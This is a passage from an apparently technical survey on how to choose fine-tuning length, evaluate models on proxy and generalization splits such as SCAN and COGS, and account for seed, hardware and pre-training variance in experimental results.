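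The repeated splits also had twice as many validation examples per run, which may explain much of the better ranking. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out a single example per run, did worst. On RTE its rank correlation was −0.51, and the chosen settings reached only 63.9% on the test set, compared with 79.4% for repeated splits. A prediction on a single example is either right or wrong, so many checkpoints tie for best and the choice among them is close to random.

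Whether more splits are worth their cost is the subject of Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. They study how precisely repeated splits measure a training method, with any early stopping done inside the training part of each split. They express the benefit as a sample gain G: averaging over K splits is as precise as a single split with a test set G times as large. Approximately,

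G = K / (1 + (K − 1)ω).

The redundancy ω is the share of the data in each test set multiplied by the correlation between two models' losses on the same examples. If 20% of the data is used for testing and all models make identical errors, ω is 0.2, and 20 splits give a gain of 4.2. In simulations, the measured gain for ridge regression, a simple linear method, was 4.1. If the models' errors differ enough to lower ω to 0.05, the gain is 10.3.

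In experiments on real data, which included fine-tuning BERT and two other language models on Yelp reviews, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. Because the computation required grows in proportion to the number of splits, Eve and colleagues suggest running three, calculating the redundancy, and continuing only if it is low. Repeating the training on one fixed split can't replace using several splits, because the result still depends on which examples happened to fall in the test set.

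One of their comparisons shows the limits of the method. With 3,000 Yelp reviews for training, BERT had a slightly higher mean accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, which usually scored higher but sometimes failed to learn. With a single split, the two means were in the right order in 24% of repetitions. Using 20 splits raised this to 56%, which is still not much better than chance.

These results concern the precision of a final score. Averaging should similarly reduce the noise in a validation curve, but Eve and colleagues did not test how well this works for choosing a training length.

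### A schedule fixed by the size of the dataset

Setting the training length by a rule, without a search, takes the least compute. Kolesnikov and colleagues fine-tune for 500 steps if the task has fewer than 20,000 labelled examples, 10,000 steps if it has fewer than 500,000, and 20,000 steps otherwise. They also set the image resolution and one form of data augmentation by rule, so each task needs only one configuration.

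The rule is crude, since at their batch size of 512 it gives 256 epochs to a task with 1,000 images, 13 to one with 19,000 and 244 to one with 21,000. It can still work if accuracy changes little once training is long enough. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) found signs of this in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, where they tried schedules from 40 to 40,000 steps on a collection of 19 image tasks (VTAB). Most runs did not improve significantly after 1,000 steps.

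Each VTAB task has 1,000 labelled images, split into 800 for training and 200 for validation. Zhai and colleagues try only two learning rates and two schedules, and choose the combination that does best on the validation images. They then retrain with it on all 1,000 images using three seeds and report the median test accuracy. Each task therefore takes seven runs, four for the search and three for the retraining.

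On the same 19 tasks, the fixed rule of Kolesnikov and colleagues gave an average accuracy of 76.3%. Their search over 40 combinations, followed by retraining on all 1,000 images, gave 78.7%. The gain of 2.4 points is not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.7 that they report for three runs under the rule. The search also varied five settings besides the length, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better length.

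Fixed settings have drawbacks too. Someone had to find them, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the fixed settings in earlier work on small datasets drew on previous test results. They may also work poorly on a new model. On RTE, a model called DeBERTa averaged 67.4% with settings made for another model, ALBERT, and 70.4% with adjusted settings. The adjusted settings may have been chosen by test accuracy, which would exaggerate the difference.

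For the task with 1,000 examples, the costs of trying one setting compare as follows.

| Procedure | Runs | Training examples per run | Validation answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 800/200 split | 1 | 800 | 200 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Ten random 800/200 splits | 10 | 800 | 2,000, with repeats |
| Fixed schedule | 1 | 1,000 | none |

### Retraining on all the examples

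After choosing a training length using 800 examples, a researcher may want to train a final model on all 1,000. In the running example, the best checkpoint came at step 250, or epoch 10. An epoch on the full set takes 31.25 steps, so the researcher can either train for 250 steps again, which is now 8 epochs, or train for 10 epochs again, which now takes about 313 steps, or about 25% more.

Keeping the 250 steps leaves the number of updates and the learning-rate schedule unchanged. This makes sense if the model mainly needs enough updates, as BERT does to train its new last layer. Each example also comes up less often, which lowers the risk of overfitting. Kolesnikov and colleagues chose the length as a number of updates in their search, so retraining with the chosen settings keeps the number of steps the same.

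Keeping the 10 epochs means the model still sees each example the same number of times, which makes sense if repetition is what limits training length. O'Neill and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since extra data did not raise their limit of about two epochs. In five of six cases, the lowest loss overall came from two epochs on 15,000 examples, and two epochs on three times the data take three times as many steps. *Practical Fine-Tuning of Autoregressive Models on Limited Handwritten Texts* (2025), a study of handwriting recognition, also carries over the number of epochs, using the lowest point of the average curve from four-fold cross-validation to set the epoch count for the final training.

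When the training set grows from 800 to 1,000 examples, the choice will often make little difference. The original run can help check this if it continued long enough. Step 313 falls halfway between epochs 12 and 13, where validation accuracy was 73.0% and 73.5%, compared with 74.0% at the peak. Those differences are one or two validation examples, so either length is defensible.

Retraining leaves no validation data, so the researcher can't use a validation score to pick a checkpoint or to notice that the new run has gone badly. Keeping the model trained on 800 examples avoids this problem but leaves a fifth of the data out of training. When Zheng and colleagues compare methods, they test the models from the individual splits and report the mean and standard deviation. When they want the best possible model, they retrain on all the labelled examples with several seeds.

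### Stopping without a validation set

With very few labelled examples, holding any out may leave too few for training. The handwriting study tests several rules for when to stop adapting a text-recognition model to one person's writing. The simplest is to stop when the model no longer makes any character errors on the training text. Another uses the model's confidence on that text. Like the training token accuracy of Kopiczko and colleagues, these rules measure how well the model fits its training data, and how closely that fit is related to performance on new data varies.

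If some training labels are wrong, a model that fits all of them has also learned the mistakes. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) addresses this problem and builds on work dating back to at least 2017.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives general support for short training. One part of its error bound never shrinks as training goes on, which favors stopping after a few epochs. The argument assumes that the pre-trained model is already reasonably close to the desired one. The theory doesn't provide a usable number of epochs, because its optimal stopping time can't be computed directly in practice.

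The handwriting study also tests setting the number of epochs for a new writer from the average fine-tuning curve of 26 other writers. This leaves all of the new writer's text for training, but it needs labelled text from the other writers and works only if the new writer's handwriting takes about as long to learn as theirs.

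## Choosing the training length on a proxy split

Early stopping and cross-validation rely on held-out examples that resemble the test examples. A generalization split removes that resemblance on purpose, and most of these splits have no validation set of their own. Csordás and colleagues list SCAN, COGS and PCFG as examples (the last two are described below). CFQ has validation sets for its MCD splits, but its creators recommend tuning only on a random split. Researchers therefore often choose their settings on a proxy split, usually an easy random split of the same dataset, and apply them to the harder splits.

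Choosing settings on the test set would leak information about the test examples into the model and inflate its score. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) measures this effect for a small network that brightens dark photographs. The score, in decibels, is higher the closer the output is to a reference photo. Training ran for 20,000 steps, with a check on validation and test images every 1,000. On a dataset whose validation and test scores moved together, picking the checkpoint by test score added 0.08 to 0.16 decibels. On a second dataset, the test set's reference photos are darker than those in training. There, picking by test score added 0.92 decibels in one run and 2.03 in the other. Both times this selected the checkpoint at step 2,000, when the network's output was still too dark and happened to match the darker test photos better. The leak can be largest where the test data differ most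 from the training data, as they do in a generalization split.

### The step count for T5 on SCAN

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* and fine-tuned it on every task for 2^18 (262,144) steps. They chose this length as a compromise between large datasets, which benefit from more fine-tuning, and small ones, which a model quickly overfits.

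SCAN is a small dataset, and Furrer and colleagues found that this length led to overfitting. They instead fine-tuned T5 on SCAN's random split, "simple", until it converged. That took about 20,000 steps, and they used the same number for the other splits. Each step processed 131,072 (2^17) tokens, so the shorter run covered about 2.6 billion tokens, compared with about 34 billion for the original length.

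The shorter run was still long for "Simple", which has only 16,728 training commands. If a command and its answer take 100 tokens on average, 20,000 steps amount to roughly 1,600 epochs, and the original length to roughly 20,000 epochs. The learning rate stayed constant at 0.003, so the researchers could choose the step count from the results of a longer run.

Furrer and colleagues explain the choice in a few sentences, which leave out most of what a reader would need to judge it. They don't report how accuracy changed with training steps on the harder splits, so it is unclear whether 20,000 steps was close to the best length there or how much accuracy the longer runs lost. They don't define convergence or say which size of T5 they used to find the number, although they fine-tuned versions from 60 million to 11 billion weights, which may well converge at different speeds. For CFQ, they ran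 all their hyperparameter searches on a random split, and they give no step count for T5.

*Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* (2021) used the same method but arrived at a very different length. It tuned T5-base (about 220 million weights) on SCAN's standard split and reused the settings on the MCD and length splits. It trained for 3,500 steps of 128 examples each, or about 27 epochs. It treated GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography that has no validation set, the same way and settled on 5,000 steps. The learning rate on SCAN was 0.0001, a thirtieth of Furrer and colleagues' rate, so a higher rate can't explain why it needed so few steps. More likely, accuracy on an easy split is about equally good over a very wide range of lengths, so the split does little to narrow the choice.

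### What the method assumes

Write A_P(t) for the recipe's mean accuracy on the proxy split after t steps, and A_T(t) for its mean accuracy on the target split. The researcher picks the length t_P that looks best on the proxy. If t_T is the best length on the target, the choice costs

A_T(t_T) − A_T(t_P).

Choosing the length on the proxy loses little accuracy on the target if the best lengths for the two are close together, or if target accuracy hardly changes between them. The proxy still works when a model gets 99% on it and 40% on the target, as long as both accuracy curves peak at about the same step. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about choosing between models. Much harder new data lead to the wrong choice only when they change which model is best.

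The assumption is hardest to check when the proxy saturates, meaning that its accuracy reaches the ceiling while the target's is still changing. Here are two invented targets with the same proxy:

| Steps | Proxy | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 98% | 30% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 60% | 38% |
| 40,000 | 100% | 70% | 30% |

Early stopping on the proxy picks 10,000 steps, because later checkpoints can only tie with that one. This is the best of the four lengths for target B but loses 25 points on target A, and the proxy scores don't distinguish the two cases. More validation examples would not help, because the proxy error is already measured precisely. A model that gets 3,000 out of 3,000 right has an error rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

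Using the "simple" split as the proxy for SCAN also changes the training data. The "simple" training set includes long commands and combinations with "jump", which the harder splits leave out of training. A model may therefore need a different number of steps just to fit the training set of a harder split.

### COGS: stopping at 100%

In COGS, a model translates English sentences such as "The puppy slept" into logical formulas. The dataset has 24,155 training examples, 3,000 validation examples from the same pool, and 21,000 generalization examples with new combinations and more deeply nested phrases. The COGS paper trained a Transformer from scratch, checked it on the validation set every 500 steps, and stopped after five checks without improvement. The Transformer got 35% of the generalization examples right.

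Csordás and colleagues got 65% accuracy from the original code just by turning off early stopping. They then rescaled the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words and their positions), stopped softening the training labels, and held the learning rate constant. Their best model reached 81% after 50,000 steps. Accuracy on the in-distribution validation set was at or very near 100% throughout, so the effect of these changes was not visible there.

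The stopping rule makes this outcome almost inevitable. Once validation accuracy reaches 100%, no later check can beat it, so a rule that tracks accuracy ends the run 2,500 steps later. With 128 examples per step, those 2,500 steps are about 13 epochs, while the full 50,000 steps are 265. Csordás and colleagues plotted generalization accuracy throughout training for several configurations, with five runs each. In some configurations, the checkpoint that early stopping would have picked had less than half the final accuracy.

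The original code was also very sensitive to chance. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 reduced the final accuracy to 2.5%, and the type of processor also affected the result. Comparing one run with early stopping to one without would therefore give weak evidence about training length. The five-run curves are much better evidence, particularly since the best settings gave stable results across seeds.

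Validation accuracy can also fail to show which choices for other settings generalize better. Three ways of scaling the embeddings all reached 100% on the validation set, but they averaged 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalization examples.

The evidence is less clear for PCFG, in which the model carries out instructions such as reversing or copying a list of symbols. Its creators trained for 25 epochs. Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 and raised accuracy from 50% to 65% on a split with longer sequences and from 72% to 87% on a split with new combinations. They attribute the gains to the extra epochs alone. However, the 65% and 87% come from the best of three embedding scalings, and the original baseline's software used a different one. With that scaling, their long runs averaged 47% and 75%, close to the original results, and varied widely between seeds. Longer training may have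 helped only because the new scaling made it stable.

Csordás and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor guide to when to stop training, even when it is measured on generalization examples. On COGS's generalization examples and on the first CFQ MCD split, average loss and accuracy both rose during training. To see why, they divided the CFQ test questions into those the model answered correctly at some point in training and those it never did. The loss on the first group fell toward zero, but the loss on the second rose by more, which fits the growing overconfidence described earlier for ordinary test sets. On PCFG, the test loss fell, rose and fell again while accuracy kept improving, so a patience rule based on loss could have stopped training during the rise. They recommend using accuracy instead, even when a validation set of generalization examples is available.

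### Why one study trained less and the other more

Furrer and colleagues shortened their training, while Csordás and colleagues extended theirs. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the amounts of training were very different. The epoch counts for Furrer and colleagues again assume 100 tokens per example.

| Study | Model and benchmark | Steps | Epochs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
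| Furrer and colleagues, rejected length | T5, SCAN | 262,144 | 20,000 |
| Furrer and colleagues, chosen length | T5, SCAN | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| *Learning to Generalize Compositionally* | T5-base, SCAN | 3,500 | 27 |
| Csordás and colleagues | from scratch, COGS | 50,000 | 265 |
| Csordás and colleagues | from scratch, PCFG | 300,000 | 237 |

The "short" T5 runs on SCAN lasted more epochs than the "long" runs on COGS and PCFG. No COGS run was close to the length that Furrer and colleagues rejected, and a COGS run of that length might also have overfitted. The stopping rules also differ. The COGS rule started counting down at the first perfect validation score, but training until a model converges can last well beyond that point.

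The warning against stopping too soon has better support. Csordás and colleagues show curves and averages over several seeds, whereas Furrer and colleagues report the overfitting in one sentence without figures. Still, the two studies used different kinds of models, which could matter. Csordás and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, and most had fewer than 50 million weights. Furrer and colleagues used T5, which starts with knowledge from pre-training that fine-tuning might damage.

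*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) shows that such damage is possible. In one experiment, a Transformer first learned commands built from 50 different basic actions, many more than SCAN has, and was then fine-tuned on SCAN's training set. The model generalized very poorly to SCAN's test set when fine-tuning updated all the weights, but almost perfectly when it updated only the input and output layers and left the main body of the network frozen. The first stage had therefore taught the network something useful for the test, and full fine-tuning failed to preserve or use it. A model trained from scratch has no comparable earlier learning to lose. The experiment doesn't vary the length of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether longer fine-tuning does more damage.

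The best evidence on pre-trained models comes from *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021). Orhan fine-tuned T5-base and T5-3B on COGS and on the seven non-MCD SCAN splits that Furrer and colleagues used. Training until the model converged on its training set always gave the best average accuracy across the splits. Some individual SCAN splits did better with early stopping, though Orhan doesn't name them or give the size of the difference. The average result supports Csordás and colleagues, but the exceptions suggest that no single step count is best for every SCAN split.

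Averaged over the seven splits, T5-base scored 65% in Orhan's runs and 69% in Furrer and colleagues' runs, while T5-3B scored 76% in Orhan's and 66% in theirs. Furrer and colleagues may have used a step count that suited the smaller model but not the larger one. The pattern could also come from differences in software and learning rate, or from chance, since they ran T5-3B only once on these splits.

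### Easy proxies in other fields

Some researchers deliberately build easy proxies to save computing time. Shleifer and Prokop (2019), in *Proxy Datasets for Training Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers from scratch with 36 configurations of learning rate, network size, optimizer and other settings. They ran each configuration on two full ten-class datasets and on several kinds of smaller proxy. To build some of the proxies, they ranked the training images by a trained model's loss and counted those with a low loss as easy.

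They then measured how much of the variation in full-data accuracy the proxy accuracy explained. A proxy made of the easiest 10% of images explained 81% of it, while the hardest 10% explained only 20%. The easiest half explained more than 95%. Training on all the images for fewer epochs worked less well than training on easy images with the same compute.

This is encouraging for easy proxies, but the test was less demanding than one on SCAN or COGS would be. The validation images came from the same pool for proxy and target, so the researchers were not predicting performance on a new kind of data. The best accuracies on the full datasets were 93% and 80%, low enough to leave visible differences between configurations. They also fixed the full training at 20 epochs, so they did not test whether a proxy finds the right length. Shleifer and Prokop suggest that easy examples might be less useful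 as a proxy when a model starts from pre-trained weights.

Nagarsekar and colleagues tested the effect of a change in data. They trained 48 configurations of a small network for 100 epochs on each of several biology tasks, then compared the ranking by validation loss with the ranking by test loss. On molecular property tasks, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, even where the test molecules had unfamiliar structures. The correlation was 0.19 when the test used new drugs. On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

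One of the protein tasks resembles SCAN's length split. The training set contained only protein variants with below-median fitness (a measure of how well the protein works), and every test variant was fitter than the best training variant. The configuration that did best on the test data had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of the one selected on the validation set. A validation set drawn from the low-fitness range could not show that a wider network trained with a higher learning rate would extrapolate better.

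Nagarsekar and colleagues had hoped to replace or supplement validation with a score computed from the trained network itself, such as how sharply its training loss rises when the weights change. In the biology tasks, no such score was consistently better than validation, and adding one to validation made the choice significantly worse on the low-fitness protein task. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) proposes a similar kind of score for choosing a robust checkpoint before any of the new data are available.

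*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports milder results from six searches for the best settings for models that outline structures in medical images. Some of the models were adapted from pre-trained ones, and others were trained specifically for the task. In five searches, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one test set from a different source, but most of the differences were tiny. For polyps, the learning rate with the best validation score also had the best average score of the four across three such test sets, at 0.757 against 0.744 for the next best. Validation on familiar data therefore seems a reasonable way to choose settings when the data change moderately, but an unreliable one when the test requires real extrapolation.

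### Checking a proxy

A researcher can test for saturation without extra data by plotting proxy accuracy against training length and looking for the point where accuracy stops changing. If accuracy peaks and then clearly declines, the researcher can use the proxy to identify a best length, at least for the proxy itself. If accuracy reaches 100% at step 8,000 and stays there, the plot only rules out lengths well below 8,000, so the researcher needs another way to choose among the longer ones.

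A researcher can choose the training length on a sibling split, which tests a similar kind of novelty with different examples. Csordás and colleagues suggest developing on one dataset and testing on another that poses the same generalization problem. For tests of length generalization, a researcher can build a sibling split from the training data alone. On SCAN's length split, where training commands need at most 22 actions, one could train on commands that need up to 16 and validate on those that need 17 to 22. This selects a training length for a new run on the full training set without using the test commands.

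Another option is to set aside some generalization examples for tuning. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) tuned two settings for COGS on such a development set, then trained with new seeds for a fixed 6,000 steps and used the last checkpoint. According to *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), the development examples were 10% of the test set. The final score should exclude those examples. Even then, it isn't directly comparable with a score from a model tuned only on familiar data, because the settings were chosen using examples like those in the test.

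Research on models trained on data from several sources, or domains, uses a similar idea. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) explains that DomainBed, a standard test suite in that field, distinguishes validation on the training domains from leave-one-domain-out validation, which reserves a whole domain for choosing the model.

A sibling split can still be a poor guide for picking a checkpoint. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 3,600 image models to recognize pairs of attributes, such as shape and size, and tested them on pairs of values missing from training. Picking the checkpoint by accuracy on familiar combinations gave a test accuracy 9.26 points below the best in the run, on average. Picking it by accuracy on one held-out combination gave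 an average gap of 9.97 points. Some of each gap is luck, since the best of many noisy test scores tends to overestimate true accuracy. A single combination is also a very small sample of what the test covers, so a sibling split with many held-out combinations might do better.

Furrer and colleagues note that a model's relative performance on one SCAN split is not strongly correlated with its performance on another, so a step count tuned on the split that holds out "jump" may be wrong for the length split. An MCD split is a better candidate for development than a split that holds out a single verb, because it covers many kinds of new combination at once.

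If no good proxy split exists, training for a fixed length and keeping the last checkpoint is a reasonable default. *Towards Understanding the Relationship* does this on COGS, with 150,000 steps. Careful checkpoint selection may gain little even without a generalization split. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), increasing the validation set from 32 to just over 300 examples improved test accuracy by about 0.3 points over 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics. In another setting, using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 improved it by up to 0.87 points, but the results were inconclusive about whether selection was better than keeping the last checkpoint.

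However the training length was chosen, the researcher can score the model on the target split at half and at double that length. For T5 on SCAN, this would mean 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps. With a constant learning rate, one 40,000-step run provides all three checkpoints and takes twice the compute of the original run. With a decaying schedule, each length needs a separate run, and the three runs together take 3.5 times the original compute. Either way, the researcher needs several seeds, because a difference like the one between seeds 1 and 2 on COGS would hide any effect of length.

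The main result should still be the score at the length chosen in advance, because reporting the best of the three would amount to tuning on the test set. If all three scores are about equal, choosing the length on the proxy split did not hurt the result. If accuracy is still rising at 40,000 steps, the reported score is lower than the model can reach. If accuracy was higher at 10,000 steps, the model had already overfitted by the chosen length.

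The same check matters when comparing models. Suppose a large T5 model scores below a small one after 20,000 training steps but above it after 10,000. The lower score then reflects a training length that didn't suit the large model, and isn't evidence that larger models generalize worse.

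## Why repeated runs of the same recipe give different scores

On COGS, a recipe that produced a working model with seed 1 failed with seed 2. Most recipes are less sensitive to the seed, but two runs of the same recipe almost never end with the same weights. How much their scores differ depends on what changed between the runs, how stable the recipe is, and which examples are in the test set.

### What can change between two runs

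The seed of a BERT run controls the last layer's starting weights, the data order and dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the signals inside the network at each step so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. T5 outputs its answers as text and needs no new layer, so two T5 runs from the same pre-trained weights differ mainly in data order and dropout. LoRA also introduces random starting weights in the small matrices it adds to the model.

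Even with the same seed, two runs can differ. A graphics processor (GPU) adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and these differences can grow over thousands of steps. In *AQLoRA* (2026), a study of low-memory fine-tuning, three runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and six runs with different seeds had one of 0.25. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the seed wasn't the main source of variation. Training software usually offers deterministic routines that avoid the problem, but the study didn't use them.

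Hardware and software also affect scores. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) got different results from different GPU models and from different versions of the software library PyTorch, so they had to keep both the same throughout their experiments.

A researcher can also vary more than the seed by drawing new training and test examples, repeating the search for good settings, or starting from a different pre-training run. Few people repeat pre-training because it is so expensive.

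### What an interval leaves out

An interval calculated from repeated runs covers only the things that changed between them. Suppose the varied sources give single scores a standard deviation of σ_v, and the sources held fixed would add σ_f if they varied too. The average of k runs then typically misses the average over all sources by

√(σ_f² + σ_v²/k).

If factors that vary between runs change scores with a standard deviation (σ_v) of 1 point, and factors held fixed across runs add error with a standard deviation (σ_f) of 2 points, the standard error estimated from the spread of five scores is 0.45 points. The typical error of their mean is 2.05 points, and a hundred runs would only reduce it to 2.00, because averaging more runs doesn't reduce the error from the fixed factors.

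Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much variance each source causes in the scores on five tasks, including RTE and the film-review task SST-2, both with BERT. They trained 200 times for each source, changing only that source. To vary the data, they drew a new training set from the pooled examples, with replacement, and tested on examples left out of the draw. Varying the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data. Repeating the search for good settings 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search, also caused about as much variance as the starting weights.

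The formula for sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the accuracy and m is the number of test examples, predicted the spread in scores from redrawing the data quite well. Most of that spread therefore seems to come from the limited size of the test set rather than from which examples the model trained on.

Researchers often change only the starting weights between runs, but Bouthillier and colleagues found that this does little to improve the estimate of a recipe's average score. It helped most on RTE, but even there, any number of such runs gave an estimate no more precise than two runs with everything redrawn, including the search for settings. Varying everything except the search gave estimates as precise as those from between two and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. 100 runs of this kind took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own search. All the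 BERT runs started from the same pre-trained weights, so these figures leave out variation from pre-training.

### BERT-large, fine-tuned 2,100 times

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with the standard three-epoch recipe, changing only the random seeds. They used one seed for the starting weights and another for the data order so they could separate the effects of the two. On three small GLUE tasks, they ran every combination of 25 weight seeds and 25 order seeds, for 625 runs per task. On SST, a larger film-review task, they used 15 of each, for 225 runs.

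The table gives standard deviations in points. The last two columns are averages over groups of runs that share one of the seeds. The MRPC score is the average of accuracy and F1, and the CoLA score is a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training examples | All runs | Same starting weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
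| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The researchers concluded that the starting weights and the data order contribute about equally to the variance in scores, but neither contributes much by itself. On RTE, for example, fixing the starting weights removes about 9% of the variance, and fixing the data order removes about 6%. Most of the rest comes from the interaction between the two, so starting weights that work well with one data order may fail with another.

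Much of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs, which scored about the same as always giving the most common label (53% on RTE). If one run in five scored 53% and the others all scored 70%, the standard deviation would be 6.8 points. A standard deviation of 6.9 points therefore doesn't mean that successful runs typically differed by that much. That figure is also specific to this recipe, since Mosbach and colleagues later had fewer failures with longer training and a corrected optimizer.

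Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others. They compared the best and worst seed of each kind on each task, and all eight differences were significant. But picking the two extremes out of 25 makes a significant result likely even when all seeds are equally good. After a correction for the number of possible pairs, only two of the eight remain significant. Better evidence is that one set of starting weights ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST, which would rarely happen by chance.

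The best RTE run answered 214 of 277 examples correctly (77.3%), compared with about 70% in earlier papers on the same model. The researchers picked this run by its score on those same 277 examples, so part of the gain is luck. Even if all 625 models had been equally good, with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors in their scores, the best would have beaten the average by almost four points.

For researchers who want one good model, Dodge and colleagues suggest starting many runs and stopping most of them early. The method starts t runs, checks them all after a fraction f of the training, and continues only the best p. If a full run takes s steps, the total cost is

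(tf + p(1 − f))s.

On MRPC, with enough compute for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41 and stop all but 11 after 30% of the training. This works because failed runs can often be spotted within the first epoch, and on the small tasks the runs rank in nearly the same order early on as at the end. The gains over training 20 runs to the end were small but fairly consistent. The researchers found the best values for these numbers by simulation on runs they already had, so someone starting a new task would probably gain a little less.

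### Real differences and test-set luck

Two models can be equally good overall and still score differently on a finite test set, because they make different mistakes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality. In one of its experiments, BERT-base and BERT-large were each fine-tuned 1,000 times on MRPC.

Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Excluding chance variation from the test set, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08. That chance variation was roughly 0.8 points for both models, but BERT-large runs also differed in quality, while BERT-base runs hardly did. Choosing seeds by validation score could therefore help with BERT-large, but it did little for BERT-base, where the top 15% of seeds beat the average on the test set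 by only 0.09 points.

### Newer and larger models

Better pre-training has not removed the problem. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has BERT's design but more pre-training, on seven tasks from GLUE and six from its successor SuperGLUE, using five seeds per task. Scores on two large GLUE tasks were very stable, with standard deviations of 0.07 points on QQP and 0.16 on QNLI.

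GLUE and SuperGLUE both include RTE. The GLUE runs averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.47 points, while the SuperGLUE runs averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. The SuperGLUE figures are consistent with three runs at about 83% and two at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, in which case no run scored near the average. The SuperGLUE recipe used twice the learning rate, which may have caused the two failures, but two failures in five runs versus none in five could also be chance.

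Training set size correlated only weakly (−0.25) with the standard deviation of scores across runs, so a small dataset wasn't the only risk factor. MultiRC, a reading task with about 27,000 training examples, had a standard deviation of 12.2 points. No seed tested, including the popular choice of 42, did well on every task.

Two runs of the same recipe can have almost identical accuracies and still answer some questions differently. On the GLUE version of RTE, two such runs gave the same answer to 92.8% of the questions, averaged over the ten possible pairs of seeds. Both were right on 80.4%, and each was right alone on about 3.6%, or about ten of the 277 questions. These differences matter to anyone who relies on individual answers.

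There is less evidence for models with billions of weights, because repeated runs take so much compute. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes comparisons across several seeds as rare for this reason and uses three seeds itself. Some large models are quite stable. In *AQLoRA*, three runs of one method on Qwen2.5-7B had a standard deviation of 0.19 points. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tunes with LoRA and changes only the seed, reports about twice as much variance from training as from the sampling of test questions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 40% of the training labels and found that Llama-2 either withstood the noise or collapsed, depending on the seed.

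The learning rate can affect the spread of scores more than the size of the model does. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds for each. With learning rates set in advance, the standard deviations of the two methods' scores differed fivefold on one model, and ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. With learning rates chosen by a search, every LoRA run scored within one point of the median for full fine-tuning.

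### Variation from the pre-training run

Almost everyone who fine-tunes BERT or T5 starts from the same published weights, which come from a single pre-training run. To find out how much the pre-training run matters, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues pre-trained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021). They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 50 fine-tuned models per size for each task.

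On MNLI, two BERT-large runs that started from the same pre-trained model gave different answers on 8.6% of the examples. For runs that started from separately pre-trained models, this rose only to 10.1%, so most of the differences came from fine-tuning. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points because gains on some examples cancelled out losses on others.

The researchers also divided up the error on each example. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average error rate is

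(1 − E[c])² + Var_P(E_F[c]) + E_P(Var_F[c]),

where P stands for the pre-training seed and F for the fine-tuning seed. The first term is the error that remains when the runs are averaged. The second measures how much the average result changes from one pre-trained model to another, and the third how much the fine-tuning runs of one pre-trained model differ. With only five runs per pre-trained model, each average is itself noisy, which makes the second term look too large, so Zhong and colleagues subtracted an estimate of that noise.

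For BERT-large on MNLI, the three terms averaged 0.111, 0.007 (pre-training variance) and 0.043 (fine-tuning variance). For the smallest model, they averaged 0.203, 0.017 and 0.036. Fine-tuning caused about six times as much variance as pre-training in the large model and about twice as much in the smallest. Across all tasks and model sizes, the ratio ranged from two to eight.

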